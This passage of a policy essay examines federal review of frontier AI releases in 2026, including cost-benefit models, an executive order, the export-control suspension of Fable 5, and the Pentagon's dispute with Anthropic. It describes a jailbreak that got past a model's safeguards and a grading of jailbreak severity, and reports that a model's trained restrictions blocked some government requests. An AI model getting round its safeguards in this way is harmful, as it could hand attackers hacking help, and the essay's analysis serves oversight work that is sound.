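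*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, by the economists Matthew Grennan and Robert Town, is more favorable to strict testing. It compares the United States with Europe, which required less testing of medical devices. More testing makes a device later and more expensive, but it also shows buyers whether the device is any good. When Grennan and Town counted both effects, they could not distinguish American policy from the policy with the greatest total benefit. A bank or hospital might also adopt an AI model sooner if independent testers had examined it, but it would have to see the results, and CAISI now publishes very few.

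### Aircraft

As an example of slow review, Castro writes that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft, whereas companies often develop AI models in months. His figure overstates the delay the FAA causes. Manufacturers normally apply while they are still designing the aircraft, and the review runs alongside design work and test flights that would take much of that time anyway.

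A long review isn't necessarily a thorough one. Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in 2012 and received it in 2017, which fits Castro's range. But the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, and its officials didn't fully understand a new flight-control system that could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA then grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months.

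The FAA delegated the work because it lacked the staff to do it all and Boeing knew the aircraft best. An agency that reviewed frontier models would be tempted to delegate for the same reasons. Officials who spent 90 days reading a developer's own test results could easily protect the public less than independent specialists who spent a week trying to break the model's safeguards.

### What carries over to software that changes every month

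A drug remains the same compound for years after the FDA approves it, but a hosted AI model may change every month as its developer retrains it, adjusts the safeguards or connects it to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell give this as one reason drug-style approval fits AI badly. Customers can also change the risk by training a model further on their own examples or building it into software that lets it carry out long tasks. Officials would have to decide which of these changes count as a new product.

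Suppose officials counted every monthly update as a new product and took 45 days to review each one. Three updates would arrive in the time they needed to review two, so the developer would have to bundle updates or let the queue grow. Repairs would wait too. If a researcher found a way around a model's safeguards, the developer would have to leave the weak version running or withdraw the model while officials reviewed the fix. A sensible rule would let repairs through at once and require a new review only when a model gained a materially new dangerous ability. Medical device regulation provides a precedent. Since 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes to a device, which the maker can then carry out without applying again.

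The drug industry's long testing times apply less well to AI. Drug trials take years largely because researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients. CAISI's testers can ask a model thousands of questions in a day, and even a careful attempt by specialists to get past its safeguards takes only weeks. The difficulty in AI is knowing what to test. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulators know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have good ways to measure them. AI testers may not have imagined the harm that matters, and more time would not necessarily help.

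A day of delay also takes a larger share of a model's useful life than of a drug's. A good drug stays useful for decades, while a model loses much of its value as soon as a better one appears. If a model stays at the frontier for six months, a 30-day review takes up a sixth of that time. Stern's pioneers lost about the same share of their time alone on the market to an extra seven months.

Sexton wants compulsory vetting, but he accepts that frontier models ship within months while agencies like the FDA can take years, or even decades if the rules are too strict. In June 2026, the FDA approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years. Sexton would therefore put a time limit on any decision to block a model and make the decision as reversible as possible. A time limit helps only if the law settles what happens when it runs out. If the company has to keep waiting,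 officials can miss the deadline without consequences for themselves. Before 1962, a drug company could sell a new drug if the FDA had not refused it within 180 days.

### How far models advance during a review

The time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, gives some idea of what users miss while they wait. It is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the horizon on METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks, doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly 109.5 days. In d days, the horizon therefore grows by a factor of 2^(d/109.5).

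| Length of review | Growth of the horizon in that time | How far users' horizon falls short because of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 21% | 17% |
| 45 days | 33% | 25% |
| 90 days | 77% | 43% |

The best public models in November had a time horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. At this rate, the horizon would be about 33 hours after 30 days and 48 hours after 90 days.

The percentages in the table do not build up from one release to the next. If every model waits 30 days, users are always 30 days behind, but progress is as fast as before. The gap widens only if reviews get longer, or if the wait makes companies invest less or learn more slowly from their users. The gap matters more if foreign competitors don't have to wait.

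The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A 10% change would put the growth over 30 days between 19% and 23%.

The value of a longer horizon is much less clear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for them than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A 21% longer horizon therefore needn't mean 21% more ability. Models are also weaker on tasks whose answers a computer can't check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked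 models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with figures for real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. If Naam is right, most users would lose less during a review than the table suggests.

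### When a delay is worth its cost

A review is worth the delay if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds the benefits that people lose while they wait. In symbols, it pays when

p × r × H > v × d

where p is the chance that the release leads to a catastrophe, r is the share of that risk which the review averts, H is the harm a catastrophe would do, v is the value of one day's access to the model, and d is the number of days of delay.

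The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that access to a model is worth $100 million a day and that a review delays its release by 30 days, which costs $3 billion. Suppose also that a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm (H) and that the review averts 30% of the risk (r). Then r × H is $300 billion, and the review breaks even when p, the probability of a catastrophe without the review, is 1%.

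For a single release, 1% is a high risk. If companies released 20 such models a year and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be about 18%. If the other inputs are right, someone who thinks ordinary releases are much safer than this should oppose a 30-day delay for all of them. But the answer depends heavily on those inputs, as the table shows by changing them one at a time.

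| Change to the invented example | Break-even chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No change | 1% |
| Officials work alongside the company, so the delay is 3 days | 0.1% |
| The delay is 90 days | 3% |
| Access is worth $1 billion a day | 10% |
| The review averts only 3% of the risk | 10% |
| The harm is $10 trillion | 0.1% |

The sharpest dispute is about r. If Castro is right about foreign open-weight models, or Lyons is right about the limits of certification, a review averts little harm, however dangerous the model is. Supporters of review can reply that r depends on what officials do during the review. It may be close to zero if they only read a file, and much higher if they find a flaw in the safeguards and the developer fixes it.

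People also disagree about p. Stout's view that models improve gradually implies that any one release adds little danger, whereas Sexton thinks models can already carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. Neither side has a record of past catastrophes from which to calculate p. People disagree less about whether H would be very large, but its size still matters. If a catastrophe could kill most of humanity, even a tiny p would justify a long delay, and the result then depends on a probability that nobody can measure.

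The value of v should include only what a new model adds to the one people already have. Opponents of approval tend to set it too high by counting everything AI can do. A nurse who waits a month for the latest model can still use the previous one to plan her ward's shifts. Society loses more benefit per day from a suspension, because it takes away something people have begun to rely on, as happened when Fable 5 went offline for nearly three weeks in June. Sexton's proposal to give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure a head start would reduce what society loses during a delay, and would probably raise r as well.

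The length of the delay is the easiest input to change, because Congress and the agencies can set deadlines and hire staff. Companies may also train fewer models if they expect every one to be delayed, a loss that the formula omits and that is harder to prevent. Peltzman's results suggest that this loss could be larger than the loss from the delay itself. The formula also omits the value of test results to buyers, which Grennan and Town found to be considerable for medical devices.

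Whether reviews are worth their cost depends largely on whether officials can tell which releases need a long one. Using the same invented figures, suppose that one of 20 releases in a year has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and the others are harmless. Holding all 20 for 30 days would cost $60 billion and prevent an expected $12 billion of harm. If a three-day test could identify the dangerous model, officials would need to hold only that one for the full 30 days. Testing all the releases would cost $6 billion and the longer review another $2.7 billion, for a total of $8.7 billion, which is less than the expected harm prevented. But if the test caught the dangerous model only half the time, the expected benefit would fall to $6 billion, the same as the cost of the testing alone.

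## What happened when the federal government stepped into releases in 2026?

To delay only dangerous releases, officials need a good test and a settled procedure for acting on the results. In June 2026, the federal government intervened in two releases within two weeks, more than a month before it finished writing such a procedure. Opponents of federal oversight think what followed confirmed their fears, while many supporters think it shows that the country needs a law.

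### From Mythos to a cancelled signing

On April 7, before the government acted, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and limited it to the Glasswing coalition of defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reported that the model had already found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary.

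Administration officials then argued in public about how to respond. On May 6, Kevin Hassett made his comparison with drug approval on Fox Business. The same day, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, posted that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). She added that it wanted the best and safest technology in use quickly. The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) took her post as a sign that drug-style approval was unlikely.

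David Sacks had left his job as the president's AI adviser in March but still co-chaired a council of science advisers. He told Fox Business that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months. According to Tech Policy Press, he wanted the government to strengthen American computer systems and leave American companies unconstrained.

By May 20 the White House had an order ready, and it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign it the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying in. Sacks had telephoned the president that morning, reportedly to warn that voluntary review could turn into licensing and give China the lead. Trump said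 of the order that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" when he spoke to reporters. His supporters were divided, since Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had asked him days earlier to make testing mandatory.

### What the June order provides

Trump signed a nearly identical order 12 days later. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable changes. The signed version shortened the government's period of early access, which some in the industry had wanted to limit to 14 days, and added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the drafters of the framework must consult.

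Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to produce a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for early access. A model that scores above a threshold on the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". A participating developer would go through these stages.

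| Stage | Who decides | Time limit in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Designation as a covered frontier model | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials | None |
| Access for federal agencies | The developer, which may decline | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Early access for trusted partners | The developer, together with the government | None |
| Public release | The developer | None |

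The public might therefore wait longer than 30 days. That period ends when the developer releases the model to its other trusted partners, and the order does not limit how long those partners can have exclusive access. If a company used the full 30 days and then gave partners another 30, the public would get the model after 60 days. Some of that wait might have happened anyway, because Anthropic had already chosen to release Mythos to partners first.

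The order covers fewer dangers than the debate about it might suggest, because only hacking ability counts towards the threshold. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. According to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, Sacks said officials had agreed to apply the order only to large advances such as Mythos, not to routine updates. That would spare developers most of the repeated reviews they fear. But the order lets the agencies set the threshold, and Sacks no longer ran AI policy. The lawyers Austin and Barsky (2026) warned in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* that a classified benchmark would make it hard for developers to know where the threshold lies.

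Section 3 ends with a disclaimer, which reassured many opponents of licensing, that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit requirement for new models. This prevents officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for such a requirement, but it doesn't ban licensing altogether. Section 5 preserves whatever powers other laws give to federal departments, and says that nobody can enforce the order against the government in court. The Commerce Department therefore kept its authority over exports, which it used ten days later.

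### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. In the preceding weeks, its staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was needed, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times (2026).

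Officials call this an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell a single company privately that a particular export requires a licence. Just Security explains that the department has used them fairly regularly to control sales of computer chips and chip-making equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes using them for AI models, and for access to those models, as unprecedented. Lawyers dispute whether export law reaches that far.

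An export rule can apply to users inside the United States, because American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country. For this purpose, a foreigner is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The letter also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not check each user's status in time, so it turned off both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

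Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the company's concerns to the White House, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Just Security. Accounts differ on how serious the finding was. Mayer Brown summarises press reports that the method unlocked the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence and that the method essentially amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. The administration maintained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*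 (2026).

On June 30, Anthropic published the results of its own tests. Many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic had not mentioned in its first statement. Every other model Anthropic tried could also write that code, including its small Haiku 4.5.

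Anthropic classed the Amazon method as a minor jailbreak. It had set Fable 5's safeguards to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to these probably harmless requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June. Anthropic had an interest in these conclusions, but anyone with the Amazon report could check the comparison because the other models were already on the market.

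Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 he let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed off the market even though it was the version with stronger safeguards. It was meant for the general public, whereas officials could choose who used Mythos 5.

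On June 30 he withdrew the remaining controls. He gave the terms in a letter seen by Reuters, and DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. In its own, more specific list of commitments, Anthropic says that when a model materially advances abilities that matter to national security, it will give the government expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and provide staff to help the testers. It also commits to notifying officials of serious jailbreaks, letting them test the fixes, and providing computing power for their research. Some of these commitments continue earlier cooperation.

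Other developers could learn little from the settlement about what would satisfy the government. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026), which is too vague for a company to design a test around. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the June letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

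### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

Officials intervened with OpenAI before the release. On June 25 Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 to approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch. An unnamed source explained that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

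OpenAI's own results make that description plausible. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software while using about a third as much output. Sol also found bugs in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, and some of the building blocks of an attack. It did not build a complete attack by itself, and OpenAI judged it to be below the company's critical level of cyber risk.

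The preview opened on June 26 to around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. It agreed to the request but objected to making such a process the default, arguing that it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. No law or order compelled OpenAI to agree, but two weeks earlier officials had forced its main rival to withdraw a model on a few hours' notice, and the Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI must have taken note. OpenAI had been working with the administration since before the Fable 5 directive, so fear of export controls was probably not its only reason to cooperate.

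CAISI ran additional tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company a green light. OpenAI released the models to the public the next day, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official rejected Axios' wording, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

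Both descriptions can be accurate, since no law required permission and OpenAI waited for it anyway. But the official's version leaves a company in a weak position, because if the government has never refused anything, a developer tired of waiting has no decision to challenge.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The order's deadline for the framework was August 1. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that it was complete and that companies would come in the next day to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

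*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) gives the best available account of the framework's scope, based on three unnamed people who spoke to Politico. They said the framework applies to the top models of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and exempts open-weight models. The exemption has some logic, because open models were less capable than the best American ones and many businesses wanted a cheaper alternative. But open-weight releases can't be reversed, so an early check would be most useful for them.

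The exemption matters more the closer open models are to closed ones. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, discusses a security firm's finding that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 had equalled Mythos. Kahn thought it had matched Mythos only in spotting flaws and saw no sign that it could combine them into working attacks by itself. He expected some open model to do so within months, and the framework as Politico described it would not cover such a model. The exemption also gives a developer that wants to avoid review a reason to publish its weights, though few companies would give away their most valuable product just to save a month.

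In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had seen it by then but most open-source developers had not. Even an exempt developer would benefit from reading it, if only to confirm the exemption and see what might end it. The framework was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown: which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether a developer may also share its models with foreign governments.

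Very little is public about how officials have used the framework since. New models continued to appear. On October 6, for example, Anthropic (2026) listed Mythos 5.1 in an expanded access programme for security professionals, which also included the members of Project Glasswing. Outsiders cannot reliably tell whether such a model went through federal review first, how long a review took, or whether it changed anything.

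### Whether the interruptions reduced any risk

The clearest gain for Fable 5 is the new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique almost every time. But Anthropic's tests suggest the technique would give an attacker very little that other models didn't already offer. During the 19 days when Fable 5 was offline, an attacker could have used GPT-5.5 to find the same flaws. When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which also found those flaws in Anthropic's tests. Unless the classifier also stops more dangerous techniques, it probably did very little to reduce the danger that prompted the directive. It also blocks more harmless requests from programmers than the old one did.

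Meanwhile, defenders lost access to Mythos 5. Approved American organisations went without it for two weeks, and on June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating access for other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. Several allied governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Nobody has published an estimate of how many repairs the interruption delayed, so its harm, like its benefit, is hard to measure.

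The suspension may also have changed what customers buy. Kahn reports that businesses, especially in Europe, concluded that they needed an alternative to American frontier models, and that more American companies were also discussing open models. The most capable open models are Chinese. If many businesses switch, American officials will have less influence over the models in use than they had before June.

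Some of the agreements that ended the dispute could reduce future risk. Anthropic began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it requires, and how easily others could discover it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first measure, and officials with such a scale might have left Fable 5 online.

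Officials still should not have ignored the warning. A major technology company had told them that a newly released model was unsafe, and they could not simply take the developer's word that it wasn't. They could easily have defended a hold of a few days while CAISI ran Amazon's prompts on other models. But the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, much longer than that comparison should have taken.

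Less is known about GPT-5.6. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration thought a staggered release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments got the model. The agencies may have done so and classified the results, but Axios' account of the extra testing mentions no flaws found and no safeguards that OpenAI changed as a result. Still, the staggered release was less disruptive than the Fable 5 suspension, because GPT-5.6 had no existing users to cut off.

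### Federal power or federal improvisation?

Opponents of licensing regard the summer as a preview of what any federal role will become. In his May article for the James Madison Institute, Loesel predicted that a regulatory choke point would inevitably become "a tool of political power", however good the intentions behind it. Wiles promised that month not to pick winners, yet by the end of June her colleagues were approving lists of organisations that could use the newest models. Thierer called the Fable 5 directive a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI. The intelligence firm Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that such measures could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

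Others blame the lack of a law. Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote in May, before any of the interventions, that without an orderly process the White House would respond to the first serious alarm with whatever it could put together under pressure, which they called "a recipe for overreach". After the directive, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, wrote in his Foundation for American Innovation post that nobody, including the officials approving the models, knew what a company had to do to get a powerful model approved.

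The events of June fit this second explanation better. The framework did not yet exist, and Lutnick acted on a warning from one company under a law that Congress wrote for other purposes. The government's specialists seem to have had little influence on the decision. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's praise covered the old safeguards as well as the new ones. An agency with a published standard would have had to say which part Fable 5 failed. It might still have made a bad decision, but Anthropic could have answered it with evidence on the first day.

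The secrecy since August is harder to call improvisation, because officials spent two months writing the framework and discussed it with the industry before choosing not to publish it. They could protect the benchmark's questions and still disclose which kinds of model the framework covers and how long a review lasts. Officials kept their discretion after the emergency had passed, as opponents of licensing would expect. But they gave up the export controls within three weeks, so the episode doesn't show that federal power over releases can only grow.

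Both sides also compare the summer's events with untested alternatives. Supporters of a statute imagine a careful law with clear criteria, but political appointees would administer that law too, and some might act as abruptly as Lutnick did. Opponents generalise from one administration, which was already fighting Anthropic in court over military contracts. The episode is strong evidence against letting officials block models without published criteria, a deadline or an appeal, but much weaker evidence against a law that includes all three.

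Repealing the June order would not be enough to keep the government out of releases altogether, because the commerce secretary's export powers come from other laws. To prevent another Fable 5 directive, Congress would have to narrow those powers, or a court would have to rule that they do not cover access to a hosted model. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a federal court for such a ruling on June 23.

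## Would a power to block releases be captured, abused or struck down?

The commerce secretary suspended Fable 5 under a law about exports. Congress could instead pass a law that gives an office clear power to block a model's release. Opponents expect the largest developers to turn such a power against smaller rivals, and presidents to turn it against companies they dislike. They also doubt that the law would survive in court, because releasing a model may be a form of speech.

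### How companies come to steer their regulator

Regulatory capture happens when the firms under a regulator steer it to their own advantage. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known explanation in 1971. Suppose a rule keeps new competitors out of a market, letting the three existing firms charge each of their 100 million customers an extra $2 a year. Each firm gains about $67 million a year and will pay lobbyists to defend the rule, but no customer will spend an afternoon fighting it to save $2. The companies that the rule keeps out have more reason to object, but many of them don't exist yet.

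Stigler concluded that industries often seek regulation, especially control over who may enter the market. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

A rule can also favour large firms even when nobody has lobbied for it. If a review costs every developer $5 million in tests and legal advice, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $20 million spends 25%. Lyons expects OpenAI and Anthropic to absorb the costs of approval much more easily than start-ups. He adds that a licence would make models more alike, because every developer would have to meet the same requirements. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme. Lyons doesn't question Altman's sincerity, but he says economists were less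 surprised by the request than most people. He quotes the economist Harold Demsetz's quip that utilities often sought regulation because of "the inconvenience of competition".

OpenAI's later conduct fits this theory less well. When officials asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 in June 2026, Altman announced it as "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress, and OpenAI objected to making the process routine. But a company may support licensing while it expects to help write the rules and oppose it once the rules delay its own product.

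The argument from cost also depends on which models need approval. Training a frontier model already costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a $5 million review would rarely determine who can afford to build one. Most AI start-ups build products on other companies' models and would never apply. A fixed threshold would be a bigger threat to them, because a small company that cheaply reproduced an old frontier model would need the same approval as OpenAI.

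Large companies can gain an advantage without any licensing law. Stan reported that the White House showed its secret review framework mainly to them. A developer that has read the framework can plan its tests and release dates around it, while its rivals have to guess. But the framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, which compete with the leading companies on price. Incumbents who had captured the process to suppress competition would be unlikely to want that exemption.

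Capture can also make a regulator too lenient. An agency may hesitate to refuse the leading developers if it borrows experts from them or if its staff hope to work for them later. The Federal Aviation Administration's reliance on Boeing employees before the 737 MAX crashes illustrates this risk. Requiring approval could then burden small companies while doing little to stop a large one from releasing a dangerous model.

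### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-documented case of possible political abuse concerns military purchases. Judge Rita Lin recounts it in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack targets by itself.

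In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and it argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

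On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defence contracts. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the armed forces and the second implies that it is essential to them.

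Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a radical left company on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

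A government threat can do much of its damage before a court narrows it. Hegseth's announcement went much further than the law. In court, government lawyers said that defence contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But by then more than 100 business customers had written to Anthropic about the risk of dealing with it, and one partner had switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

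### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. Lin ruled on the older law in August. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on the newer one in September.

| | Lin's ruling, August 27 | D.C. Circuit's ruling, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the military code, enacted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
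| Whose sabotage or manipulation it covers | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond | No | Yes |
| Result | The designation was illegal | The exclusion stands, by two votes to one |

Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. But once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive for the punishment, the government had to prove that it would have done the same anyway. Lin found that it had not proved this. Michael's four-page memorandum, the only justification in the government's record, says the risk rose partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". It also warns that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. The evidence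 showed that Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government's lawyers largely dropped the claim.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas took a different view of the risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. Lin had considered similar evidence and found it weak. The refusals she discussed took place at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. As for the operation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection.

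The appeals judges also disagreed about what Congress meant. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority gave "manipulate" a neutral meaning, so a supplier can be a risk because of what it does, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who subvert products by deception. She said the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case. Henderson's point still matters beyond military contracts, because every frontier developer builds limits into its models and critics of the industry usually want more of them. A law that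 treats such limits as manipulation gives officials a way to punish a company for its safeguards.

Several opponents of federal approval took Anthropic's side, although the company favours regulation. The Cato Institute joined a brief in the California case with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026), and Dean Ball signed one in the D.C. Circuit. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

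### What the dispute reveals about motive

The evidence of retaliation is strong. Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's public refusal, he attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology, and his department kept negotiating with a supplier it had just called a threat to national security. The best evidence for the government is a memorandum of January 9, in which Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" term into every AI contract, so he had a general policy before the quarrel became public. That policy explains why the Pentagon would stop buying from Anthropic, but not why Hegseth tried to stop thousands of other companies from dealing with it.

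It is harder to draw conclusions from this dispute about the June export controls, because a different department imposed them, after Amazon had reported a weakness in Fable 5. The Center for American Progress, which accuses the administration of a long history of targeting its enemies, concedes that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

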